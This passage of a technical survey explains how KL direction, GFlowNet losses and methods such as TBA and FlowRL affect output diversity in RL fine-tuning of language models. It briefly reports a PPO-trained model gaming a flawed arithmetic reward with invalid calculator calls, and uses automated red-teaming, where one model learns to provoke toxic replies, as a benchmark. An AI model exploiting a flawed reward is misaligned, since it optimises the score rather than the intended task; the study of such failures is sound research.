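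Dymetman shows how a restricted network and a low β can together produce collapse. In the example, three of five possible outputs are valid, and the network is limited to two imperfect policies. The first is valid 93% of the time and divides its valid outputs in the same proportions as the filtered target. The second is valid 98% of the time but produces the same output in 88% of all samples. One can calculate from the paper's probabilities that KL-regularized training selects the first policy when β is above about 0.064. Below that value it selects the second, because the 5-point gain in validity outweighs the KL penalty for narrowness, even though the target itself remains varied.

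Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 model that had been fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. The two models have the same architecture, so the network could certainly represent the target. With reverse KL, the policy's entropy dropped markedly at first, but the policy then recovered and converged to the target. With forward KL, progress was slow throughout, and the policy moved away from the target as measured by total variation. These results, averaged over three runs, support GX-Chen and colleagues on where training ends. They also show that the direction of KL affects how the policy changes during training, so a reverse KL run that stops early could lose variety that it would later have regained.

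Some collapses fit neither explanation. In the 1-or-2 experiment, nearly every ordinary run settled on one answer, although the network could easily represent a target that contained both. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse in *MaD-RL*. They taught Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems in five languages, used about equally often, and then rewarded only correctness, with a KL penalty toward that starting point. The model came to favor Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another. The ideal solution would have kept each language roughly in proportion to its share of the starting model's correct solutions, so the target is hard to blame for such a strong collapse unless accuracy differed enormously between languages. The feedback loop described by Sinha and colleagues, in which common answers receive more reinforcement, is a more likely cause.

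The direction of KL can still affect how easily a policy escapes such a collapse. Lochab and colleagues point out that when the target is an even spread, the gradient of reverse KL weights each answer by its current probability. Suppose the target divides probability equally between two answers and the policy gives one of them only 0.1%. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, a gradient step on forward KL raises the rare answer's score by 0.499 times the step size, compared with 0.007 times for reverse KL. However, the forward KL figure is an average over samples, and it comes mostly from samples of the rare answer, which each have a weight of 500 and will usually be absent from a small batch.

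### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The Lean comparison can't settle the dispute because plain GRPO had no KL penalty and therefore no unique target, and α close to 1 amounts to the same thing. A decisive test would train copies of one network toward the same explicit target, changing only the divergence and keeping β positive so that reverse KL stays finite. The experimenters would have to train until the policies stopped changing, then repeat the test with a broader target.

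If Kruszewski and colleagues are right, the forward KL policy should remain more varied at the end of training, at least when the target is too complex for the network. GX-Chen and colleagues' view implies instead that the difference in variety between the two policies should close, and that a more varied target should make both more varied. If the difference appeared early and closed later, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the direction of the KL divergence would matter mainly for runs that stop early.

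Kulkarni and colleagues come close to this design. Each of their prompts has five valid answers, such as the names of the oceans, and the developer specifies how often each should appear. Training uses pseudo-rewards like those of f-DPG and estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in a group of 32 samples. They compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and a squared-error objective in 48 runs. One target was uniform, and the other excluded two answers and split the probability equally among the remaining three. Across their experiments, the KL and Jensen–Shannon objectives came closer to the uneven target than squared error did. But a model with 4 billion parameters can easily represent a distribution over five short answers, so this design tests only the flexible case. Every run also kept a KL penalty toward the initial model, which shifts the ideal solution away from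 the specified frequencies.

Kruszewski and colleagues propose a different test for future work, in which α starts low and rises gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high α throughout, the training path would matter. If the two had equal coverage, the best solution available to the network would matter more. The filtered target stays the same throughout, so this test can't show whether a different target would have helped. It would also need a long final phase at high α, because otherwise any extra variety might be left over from the early phase. And if α ended very close to 1, the objective would barely distinguish varied policies from narrow ones of equal accuracy, so even lasting variety would be weak evidence about reverse KL toward a well-defined target.

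### Divergence as a penalty

So far the divergence has measured the distance from the policy to the target. Developers can also change the divergence in the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. This has a different effect, because the reference model's outputs include wrong answers, and a forward KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping those too. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty doesn't follow the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about mass-covering may not apply.

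Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL penalties for lost coverage and propose forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. They first sample eight answers to each prompt from the original model. Prompts that it usually answers correctly go into a rehearsal set, where they train the policy without using the reward, only to stay close to the original model on a stored correct answer. On all other prompts, they train the policy to maximize reward with no divergence penalty. With forward KL, training on the rehearsal set is ordinary supervised training on the original model's correct answers.

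They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using the Bird dataset. The table also shows results on Spider, a different set of query problems, and average pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64. "Single answer" means the model's most probable output.

| Method | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
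| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon rehearsal | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL have almost the same pass@16 on Bird, and all four trained models score below the original model. The large differences appear on tasks outside the training data, where rehearsal preserves old skills much better. These differences reflect forgetting more than variety among answers to one prompt.

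The runs in the main comparison also differ in more than the direction of KL. The reverse KL run used a penalty weight of 0.01, against 0.2 for the Jensen–Shannon run in the table, and only the new method rehearses stored correct answers. Three runs of the new method with α-divergences give a fairer comparison. (In this paper a higher α is closer to forward KL, the opposite of α-DPG.) As α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, pass@16 increased from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider. The direction of the divergence seems to have some effect, but less than the main comparison suggests.

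The choice of prompts for rehearsal also mattered. When Li and colleagues used every prompt for both rehearsal and reward training, with Jensen–Shannon as the divergence, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

For models trained on mathematics, the results depended on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k over seven tests rose from 65.4% before training to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with a reverse KL penalty and 70.4% with forward KL rehearsal. With Llama, it fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO, 49.6% with reverse KL and 54.4% with forward KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which uses the penalty to judge individual tokens, reverse KL instead worked better than forward KL on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

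The diversity of the reference model's solutions may matter more than the direction of the divergence. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties of different strengths on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and compared them with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, the initial model had a diversity score of 0.91. A penalty with β = 0.3 kept diversity at 0.93 with a pass@8 of 82.5%, while replay had a diversity score of 0.56 and a pass@8 of 79.7%. On a mathematics task, the same penalty left diversity at 0.10 and cut pass@8 to 20.7%, while replay had a diversity score of 0.04 and a pass@8 of 81.6%.

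## How does GFlowNet fine-tuning work?

The GFlowNet fine-tuning loss is valid for responses from any source, including a stored file of good answers. Training therefore doesn't require samples from the reference model, as reward-weighted regression does, or the probability of each sample under the model that generated it, as distributional policy gradient does.

### Probability as flowing water

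Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks in 2021 to propose candidate molecules. Hu and colleagues trace the idea to the need for varied, high-reward candidates in scientific discovery. A chemist who can test a hundred molecules gains little if they are all nearly identical to the one with the best predicted score.

A program can design a molecule by starting from nothing and attaching one fragment at a time. This process is like water running through pipes. The source is the empty object, each junction is a partly built molecule, each pipe adds one fragment, and each drain is a finished molecule. No water leaks, so as much leaves each junction as enters it. If every drain receives an amount equal to its molecule's reward, the source must supply the sum of all the rewards, which is the normalizer Z. A drop that takes each pipe at a junction with probability proportional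 to the pipe's flow will reach each molecule with probability equal to that molecule's reward divided by Z. Training a GFlowNet means learning the proportions in which the flow splits at each junction, which *Flow of Spans* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the forward policy.

The same molecule can be built by attaching its fragments in many orders. Its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes, and there are usually too many to add up. GFlowNets therefore also use a backward policy, which specifies how much of the flow into each junction came from each of its possible predecessors, or parents. This divides a molecule's reward among the routes that lead to it, giving each route its own target, so training can check one route at a time.

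Text is an easier case because every prefix has exactly one parent. A language model that writes from left to right can reach "the cat sat" only from "the cat". The network of pipes is therefore a tree, and the backward policy doesn't need to be learned because it always gives that one parent probability 1. The forward policy is the language model itself.

Xue and colleagues consider the tree limiting because it allows only one route to each text. Their model adds whole phrases, so it can reach "ABCD" from "AB" directly or through "ABC". Their backward policy gives equal probability to every phrase that could have been added last. They evaluated the model with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. When it chose the most probable phrase at each step, their model scored 30.8, compared with 26.6 for token-by-token GFlowNet fine-tuning and 19.9 for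 ordinary fine-tuning. The extra routes may explain only part of the higher score, because their model also retrieves phrases from documents and the token-by-token GFlowNet does not.

In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, where different sequences of tactics can lead to the same intermediate state. They expected that learning a backward policy would be difficult and add another source of instability, so they instead included all previous tactics in the description of each state. Two routes to the same proof state then end at different states in the graph, which makes the graph a tree again.

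### Trajectory balance

For a single prompt, let P(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) again be the unnormalized target. The policy matches the target exactly when

Z · π(y) = P(y) for every response y.

The left side is the amount of water that the source sends to y, and the right side is the amount that y should receive. Taking logarithms, moving everything to one side and squaring gives the trajectory balance loss introduced earlier, with the estimate Ẑ in place of the unknown Z:

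L(y) = (log Ẑ + log π(y) − log P(y))².

The loss can be zero for every response only if the estimate Ẑ equals Z. Zero loss on a response y means that Ẑ · π(y) = P(y). Summing this equation over all responses gives Ẑ = Z, because the policy's probabilities sum to one and the values of P(y) sum to Z.

Suppose a model can answer "How was it?" only with an empty string, "Great" or "Great fun". The unnormalized target gives these answers weights of 1, 4 and 3, which sum to Z = 8. The current policy stops immediately with probability 0.2 and otherwise writes "Great". After "Great", it stops half the time and otherwise adds "fun" and stops.

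| | No words | "Great" | "Great fun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight P | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Policy | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Gap, with Ẑ = 8 | 0.470 | −0.223 | 0.065 |
| Loss | 0.221 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

For "Great fun", the policy's probability is 0.8 · 0.5 · 1 = 0.4. The gap is log(8 · 0.4/3) = log 1.067 = 0.065, and its square is 0.004. A training step lowers the probability of a response if its gap is positive and raises it if the gap is negative. When the responses are sampled from the policy itself, this lowers reverse KL on average.

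### Estimating the normalizer

Every prompt has its own Z(x), so a single learned number isn't enough. Ho and colleagues added a small layer that reads the policy's internal representation of a theorem and predicts log Z for it, and they trained this layer together with the policy. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, avoid the extra layer by averaging over K responses to the same prompt:

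log Ẑ(x) = (1/K) · Σ [log P(y) − log π(y)].

If the policy matched the target, every term in this sum would equal log Z, no matter where the responses came from. In the example, one copy of each response gives the terms log 5 ≈ 1.61, log 10 ≈ 2.30 and log 7.5 ≈ 2.01. Their average is 1.98, so Ẑ is about 7.2 instead of 8. The gaps become 0.37, −0.33 and −0.04.

These gaps add up to zero because the estimate is an average, so the mean loss is the variance of log P(y) − log π(y) within the group, which is 0.081 here. Training pushes the policy to make log P(y) − log π(y) the same for all responses to a prompt, which is equivalent to making π proportional to P. The documentation of torchgfn, a software library for GFlowNets, also describes its version of the loss as a variance.

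The average requires several responses per prompt, and using too few makes the updates noisy. Bartoldson and colleagues typically used 20, while comparable methods use about 4. They kept the batch size down by including fewer prompts.

### Subtrajectory balance

In the example, the loss for "Great fun" is almost zero even though both of the policy's probabilities are wrong. The policy writes "Great" with probability 0.8 when it should be 0.875, and then adds "fun" with probability 0.5 when it should be 0.429. The two errors nearly cancel when the probabilities are multiplied, so they show up only in the trajectory balance loss for the other responses.

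Hu and colleagues use a loss that also checks the steps in between. It requires the flow F(s) through each prefix s, which GFlowNets for other kinds of object usually learn with a separate network. For text, Hu and colleagues obtain it from quantities that are already available. A response can end at any prefix, and the water that stops there must equal the weight of that prefix as a finished response:

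F(s) · π(stop|s) = P(s), so F(s) = P(s)/π(stop|s).

If the policy is correct, the flow through an earlier prefix sᵢ, multiplied by the probability of writing the tokens that lead from it to a later prefix sⱼ, equals the flow through sⱼ. Subtrajectory balance squares the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides and adds up the results for every pair of prefixes in a response:

L(y) = Σ (log [F(sᵢ) · π(sⱼ|sᵢ)/F(sⱼ)])², over all i < j.

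The flow through the empty prefix takes the place of a separate Ẑ. In the example, the estimated flows are 1/0.2 = 5 at the empty prefix, 4/0.5 = 8 at "Great" and 3/1 = 3 at "Great fun".

| From | To | Flow sent | Flow expected | Log of ratio | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Great" | 5 · 0.8 = 4 | 8 | −0.693 | 0.480 |
| "Great" | "Great fun" | 8 · 0.5 = 4 | 3 | 0.288 | 0.083 |
| Start | "Great fun" | 5 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 2 | 3 | −0.405 | 0.164 |

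The loss for "Great fun" is now about 0.73. The signs also show that too little flow reaches "Great" and too much continues from there to "Great fun".

Subtrajectory balance needs a weight for every prefix, as if the response ended there. Hu and colleagues use targets built from a language model's probabilities, which exist for any string, but a checker can't sensibly grade the first half of a calculation. Xue and colleagues compare only prefixes that form complete sentences. The estimated flows also depend on the policy's own probability of stopping, and *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) warns that applying subtrajectory balance to text can make that probability drift.

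Both losses come from the flow picture, but they are closely related to objectives already known in reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues note that for text, subtrajectory balance is equivalent to path consistency, a 2017 objective for maximizing reward plus entropy. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) shows a similar equivalence for the version of trajectory balance whose target includes a pretrained model.

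### Reusing old samples

Suppose a policy gives response B from the four-response example a probability of 0.001, while B's target probability is 0.351. B appears about once in 1,000 fresh samples, but if it is stored, trajectory balance can use it in every batch. B's gap is log(0.001/0.351) = −5.9, so each use raises its probability. The calculation doesn't depend on which model generated B.

Hu and colleagues fill each batch from three sources. Some responses come from the current policy and some from the same policy at a different sampling temperature, which makes unusual responses more common. The rest come from a replay buffer, a store of earlier responses. In one experiment, they discarded the lowest-reward responses from the buffer as better ones arrived.

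A developer can also fill the buffer before training starts. *GFlowPO* (2026) describes a model that learns to write prompts for another language model. On a cause-and-effect task, the resulting prompts reached 88% accuracy when the buffer started with some candidates and 80% when it started empty. Both versions sampled the same total number of prompts.

The target remains the ideal solution whatever the source of the training responses, but while gaps remain, the contents of the batches determine which ones the network closes first. A buffer that favors high rewards can therefore reduce coverage, the problem it was meant to solve. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance* describes this as a rich-get-richer collapse and proposes selecting stored responses for diversity and length as well as reward. In Ho and colleagues' Lean experiments, replay cut training time by 14% but made training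 unstable about halfway through. Plain supervised fine-tuning on known proofs also solved at least as many held-out theorems as the GFlowNet versions.

### Early experiments with sentences and stories

In 2023, Hu and colleagues experimented with models that are very small by today's standards. In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to continue a passage with sentences that were both likely and varied. They set each sentence's target probability proportional to the original model's probability of the whole sentence raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1.

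Sampling at a low temperature doesn't reproduce the target distribution, because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. As the temperature T approaches zero, the target concentrates on the most probable complete sentence, but token-by-token sampling picks the most probable next token each time, which can lead to an improbable sentence.

The experiment used 1,000 short passages from the web, 50 of them for validation. For each passage, it measured the highest probability among eight continuations and their diversity, defined as the average embedding distance between pairs. The baselines generated text from the model without fine-tuning it, using methods that included ordinary sampling, sampling restricted to likely tokens, and beam search, which extends several candidate sentences in parallel. The strongest baseline was diverse beam search, which also favors candidates that differ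 from one another.

At low T, the GFlowNet-trained model found more probable sentences than diverse beam search. With five times as many candidates, diverse beam search reached similar probabilities, but its sentences were noticeably more alike. The trained model's sentences were about as diverse as those of the most diverse baselines. Hu and colleagues plotted these results and described only the ordering in the text. In one example, diverse beam search continued a passage about making hockey popular in Houston with "That's why I'm here" and "That's why I'm doing this", while the trained model wrote one sentence about a long-held wish and another about a childhood visit to an ice arena.

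The second experiment used five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing. The target was the distribution of fourth sentences given both the beginning and the ending, but a model that writes from left to right tends to ignore the ending. Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the story collection to score how plausible a story was. They then trained on 900 stories and tested on 100 others. The table gives two measures of similarity to the human-written sentence, followed by GPT-4's rating of the story's coherence from 1 to 5.

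| Method | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The original stories received an average rating of 4.3. A sentence scores higher on these measures if it fits the story and resembles one reference, so they don't measure variety. Neither text experiment included a model trained to maximize reward.

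### Chains of reasoning as samples

Hu and colleagues compared GFlowNet fine-tuning with PPO on arithmetic. They treated the steps between a question and its answer as hidden text to sample, and weighted each chain of steps by a language model's probability of writing that chain followed by the correct answer. The policy was GPT-J with a calculator that could evaluate only two numbers at a time, so the model had to break each sum into steps. Training problems had three or four numbers.

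| Accuracy | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found sequences with a high reward that weren't valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues conclude that matching the whole distribution protected their model from a flawed reward. But their replay buffer, which started with 50 worked solutions, may matter as much. They report quite poor results when it started empty. PPO learns from the policy's own samples and has no such buffer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of matching the distribution from the effect of good stored examples.

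Another task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review states a fact or an opinion. The GFlowNet model was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning with 10 labeled examples (71.4% against 64.3%), but slightly less accurate with 50 (87.7% against 89.7%).

### Generating and learning at the same time

Bartoldson and colleagues use the ability to learn from old samples mainly to speed up training. A model has to generate a response one token at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished response in one pass. In ordinary PPO or GRPO training, the update has to wait for the slow generation step. Their system, Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA), runs generation and updates on separate processors.

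1. Several searchers, each with a slightly outdated copy of the policy, generate responses, score them and store them.
2. Meanwhile, one trainer draws responses from a shared buffer and updates the policy with trajectory balance, using the group average for log Ẑ.
3. After every few updates, both sides pause briefly. The searchers' new responses go into the shared buffer, and the searchers receive the latest policy.

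For each prompt, the trainer randomly samples either the newest responses or older ones stored in a buffer. It samples the older ones sometimes uniformly and sometimes with a preference for high rewards, because always favoring high rewards could cause mode collapse. The buffer keeps only one copy of each response, which stops a common response from filling a batch.

On GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, TBA raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 40.3% to 54.6% in 82 minutes on four A100 processors. VinePPO, a version of PPO and the only baseline with comparable accuracy, would have taken nearly 50 times as long by the TBA paper's estimate. The fastest baseline, an asynchronous method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, took 1.5 times as long and was 1.8 percentage points less accurate.

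For summaries of Reddit posts, TBA was about five times as fast as that kind of asynchronous baseline. In the comparison with ordinary training, its summaries were about as good as those from the other methods. Their win rate, judged by a larger reward model, was 86%, the same as PPO's and close to the 82% and 85% of two other methods.

Although the loss is valid for samples of any age, TBA worked best on both tasks with a large share of recent ones. On summaries, the win rate was 82% when 50% of prompts used the newest responses, but 67% when only 40% did. GSM8K was more sensitive to sample age, and its main runs used the newest responses for 95% of prompts and updated the searchers after every two training steps.

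The target also changed during training because β fell, from 0.012 to 0.004 on GSM8K and from 1 to 0.05 on summaries. At β = 0.004, the GSM8K target is practically the reference model restricted to correct answers.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured diversity only in their third task, automated red-teaming, in which one model learns to write prompts that provoke harmful replies from another. Diversity matters in this task because a developer wants to find many different weaknesses. Diversity is the average distance between the prompts' embeddings, and success is the share of prompts that provoked a toxic reply. The baseline was an existing GFlowNet method that alternates between generation and training on a single processor.

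| Attacking model | Method | Processors | Hours | Diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Baseline | 1 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 16 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 96.0% |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Baseline | 1 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA, larger buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 0.37 | 94.8% |

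With GPT-2, TBA's prompts were much less varied than the baseline's, even with 64 processors, though adding searchers improved both diversity and success. With Llama, its prompts were slightly more varied than the baseline's but succeeded less often, and the larger buffer, which held more old samples, widened both differences. The speedups also depended on extra hardware. The Llama runs used 46 processor-hours, compared with the baseline's 37, while the smallest GPT-2 run used about 7, compared with 12.

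The first version of the paper listed improved diversity among TBA's three advantages, but the red-teaming results support this only in part. GSM8K accuracy is measured on the model's single most probable answer, so it doesn't show whether the model can still produce other answers. In the final version, which adds models of up to 7 billion parameters, Bartoldson and colleagues emphasize speed, performance and high accuracy as the samples get older, and their abstract no longer lists improved diversity as a benefit.

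## Does it keep reasoning more varied than PPO and GRPO do?

Zhu and colleagues' FlowRL applies a GFlowNet loss to long chains of reasoning. In their tests, it beats PPO and GRPO on average accuracy and scores nearly twice as high on diversity. But it did worse than GRPO in a later comparison, and the diversity scores come from a language model that graded answers to 60 competition problems. The loss is also much closer to GRPO's than its description suggests.

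### FlowRL's loss

For a response y of L tokens, the loss is

w · (log Ẑ(x) + (1/L) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 15 · r̂)².

This would be trajectory balance at a temperature of 1/15 without w, the division by L and the hat on r. A small three-layer network, randomly initialized and trained alongside the policy, predicts log Ẑ(x) from the policy's internal representation of the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues divide the log-ratio by L because responses of up to 8,192 tokens otherwise made the gradients explode. The normalized reward r̂ is the reward minus the mean reward of eight responses to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those eight rewards. GRPO computes its advantages the same way. If two of the eight responses are correct, r̂ is 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six.

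The weight w is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated it. FlowRL clips w to keep it near 1 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

### Accuracy on mathematics and code

Zhu and colleagues trained two general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics problems. They drew 16 answers to each test problem at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and averaged their accuracy.

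| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, before training | 4.6% | 2.1% | 28.6% | 52.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| 32B, PPO | 26.9% | 20.4% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 28.8% | 37.9% | 43.3% |
| 32B, GRPO | 23.1% | 14.6% | 76.9% | 61.6% | 19.0% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| 32B, FlowRL | 24.0% | 21.9% | 73.8% | 80.8% | 38.2% | 51.8% | 48.4% |
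| 7B, before training | 4.4% | 2.1% | 30.8% | 54.5% | 22.4% | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B, PPO | 9.4% | 7.3% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 26.5% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 13.5% | 9.8% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.5% |
| 7B, FlowRL | 15.4% | 10.8% | 54.5% | 67.0% | 31.4% | 34.6% | 35.6% |

FlowRL leads GRPO by 10 points on average at 32B and by 3 points at 7B. PPO beats FlowRL on AIME 2024 at 32B. Both baselines beat it on AMC at both sizes, by 9 to 10 points at 7B. When Zhu and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from the 7B models, GRPO also scored slightly higher than FlowRL on AIME 2025.

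Three benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad) account for more than 90% of the lead over GRPO at 32B. The GRPO baseline looks oddly weak on them. On Minerva, the 32B model scores lower after GRPO training than before it, and lower than the 7B model trained with GRPO.

Answer format might be part of the reason. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while these three benchmarks include formulas and physical quantities, which a checker can more easily fail to recognize. In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained control models only to put the final answer in the required box. That alone raised average accuracy on a similar set of benchmarks from 20.9% to 29.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 25.0% to 36.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Nobody has checked how many of the GRPO model's wrong answers were wrong only in format.

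On code, FlowRL leads on every measure. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| | LiveCodeBench, average | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7% | 49.5% | 887 | 80.9% |
| PPO | 35.1% | 54.5% | 1403 | 82.3% |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 52.3% | 1314 | 80.1% |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 56.3% | 1549 | 83.3% |

The pass@16 column is the paper's only measure of coverage. LiveCodeBench has 279 problems here, so FlowRL solved 157 of them at least once in 16 attempts, PPO 152 and GRPO 146. FlowRL's lead shrinks slightly with more attempts, from 4.7 points to 4.0 against GRPO and from 2.3 to 1.8 against PPO. One would expect the lead to grow if variety were FlowRL's main advantage.

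A later comparison found the opposite result on mathematics. *Beyond Mode Collapse* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, on a different problem set. GRPO averaged 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%, and GRPO scored higher on all six benchmarks.

### What dividing by length does to the target

The loss is zero when the bracket is zero for every response. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(L · (15 · r̂ − log Ẑ(x))).

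If all responses have the same length L, the Ẑ term is the same for each, and the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(15 · L · r̂). Dividing the log-ratio by L therefore has the same effect on the target as multiplying the reward by L. At 1,000 tokens, the effective temperature falls from 1/15 (0.067) to 1/15,000 (about 0.00007). This is far below 0.001, the KL coefficient at which GX-Chen and colleagues found that small reward differences already make a target extremely lopsided.

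With a checker that returns 1 or 0, the ideal solution barely changes. When two of eight responses are correct, r̂ is 2.3 higher for a correct response than for a wrong one. Even at a temperature of 1/15, this difference multiplies the odds of the correct response over the wrong one by about 10¹⁵. Either way, the ideal solution is practically the reference model restricted to correct responses, with those of equal length kept in their original proportions.

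The division has a larger effect on how strongly the loss preserves those proportions. Suppose A and B are correct responses of 1,000 tokens each, and training has raised the odds of A over B to 100 times their reference value. Without the division, the brackets for A and B differ by log 100, or 4.6, which is noticeable next to the difference of about 35 between right and wrong responses. With the division, they differ by only 0.0046, so the loss hardly penalizes the imbalance and in practice comes close to pure reward maximization.

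*GFlowRL* uses the same division and derives the same factor of L, but describes the bias as mild because responses to a reasoning problem tend to have similar lengths. This is a fair description of one distortion. At zero loss, all correct responses get the same average boost per token, so longer ones gain more in total. Suppose the reference model writes each of two correct responses 10% of the time and is otherwise wrong. The ordinary target would give each response half the probability. If their lengths are 900 and 1,000 tokens, and r̂ stays fixed, the shorter response gets 46% and the longer one 54%. With lengths of 500 and 1,000, the shares become 27% and 73%.

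Even when the lengths are similar, however, the temperature still falls by a factor of L, and this drop is what weakens the protection of variety.

PowerFlow avoids this by also dividing the target's log-probability by length, so responses of equal length keep exactly the proportions the target assigns them. Chen and colleagues estimate that their correction reverses the order of about 9% of response pairs, and the two responses in each of those pairs differ in length. If FlowRL also divided its reward term by L, it would keep its temperature of 1/15 for responses of equal length.

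Group normalization also makes the target shift as the policy improves and from one batch to the next. A correct response has a normalized reward r̂ of 2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but 0.38 if seven are correct.

### Target, squared loss or early stopping?

The target can influence the result only if training gets reasonably close to it, and FlowRL's training probably doesn't. Because r̂ averages zero in every group, the value of log Ẑ that minimizes the loss is close to zero until the policy has moved far. *GFlowRL* reports that the learned values of log Ẑ have a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. By comparison, the reward terms in the example with two correct responses are 26 and −8.7.

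With log Ẑ near zero, bringing the bracket to zero for a wrong response would require making each of its tokens about 6,000 times less likely on average than under the reference model. For a correct response, each token would have to become about 10¹¹ times more likely, which is impossible for any token the model was at all likely to write. The log-ratio term thus stays small throughout, and the bracket is roughly −15 · r̂. A training step then moves the policy along

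30 · w · r̂ · (1/L) · ∇log π(y|x).

On fresh samples, the original version of GRPO without a KL penalty follows r̂ · (1/L) · ∇log π(y|x), which is the same direction. The factor of 30 should matter little because the usual optimizer, AdamW, rescales its updates. At the first step, when the policy still equals the reference model, the two methods differ only in the log Ẑ term.

This would explain a surprising result in *GFlowRL*, which replaced the learned log Ẑ with random numbers of the same mean and spread. The 7B model averaged 36.2% accuracy with the random numbers and 35.6% with the learned version. At 32B the random version did worse than the learned one, at 44.7% against 48.4%, but it still beat PPO and GRPO. Most of FlowRL's lead over GRPO therefore doesn't depend on an accurate normalizer.

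A learned normalizer can be useful. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) reformulates it to estimate the model's accuracy on each prompt during training, and uses the estimates to choose which prompts to train on and which responses to replay. FlowRL, however, subtracts the group average from the rewards, which removes most of the information about accuracy before the network can learn it.

If the target contributes little, the squared loss is the next candidate explanation. On fresh samples, its average gradient is that of an ordinary policy gradient, so squaring can't explain much by itself. But FlowRL and GRPO both reuse slightly old samples, and they handle them differently. GRPO drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. FlowRL limits the weight w but keeps the whole response. When Zhu and colleagues removed w, the 7B model's accuracy fell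 from 35.6% to 26.7%, a drop almost three times FlowRL's lead over GRPO. They don't report giving GRPO the same weights, which would be an easy test.

FlowRL also tests values other than 15 for the factor. Accuracy was 31.3% at 5, 34.4% at 10, 35.6% at 15 and 35.1% at 30. At 5, where the target is broadest, FlowRL scores below GRPO. This is evidence against the idea that a broad target produces the accuracy gains, although a smaller factor also makes the noise from log Ẑ relatively larger.

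Early stopping could explain the extra variety. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but that doesn't always move two policies equally far from the reference model. A policy that has moved less will keep more of the reference model's variety, whatever loss it was trained with. Zhu and colleagues report neither the entropy of the trained policies nor their KL divergence from the reference model, so we can't tell whether FlowRL is more varied than GRPO at the same distance.

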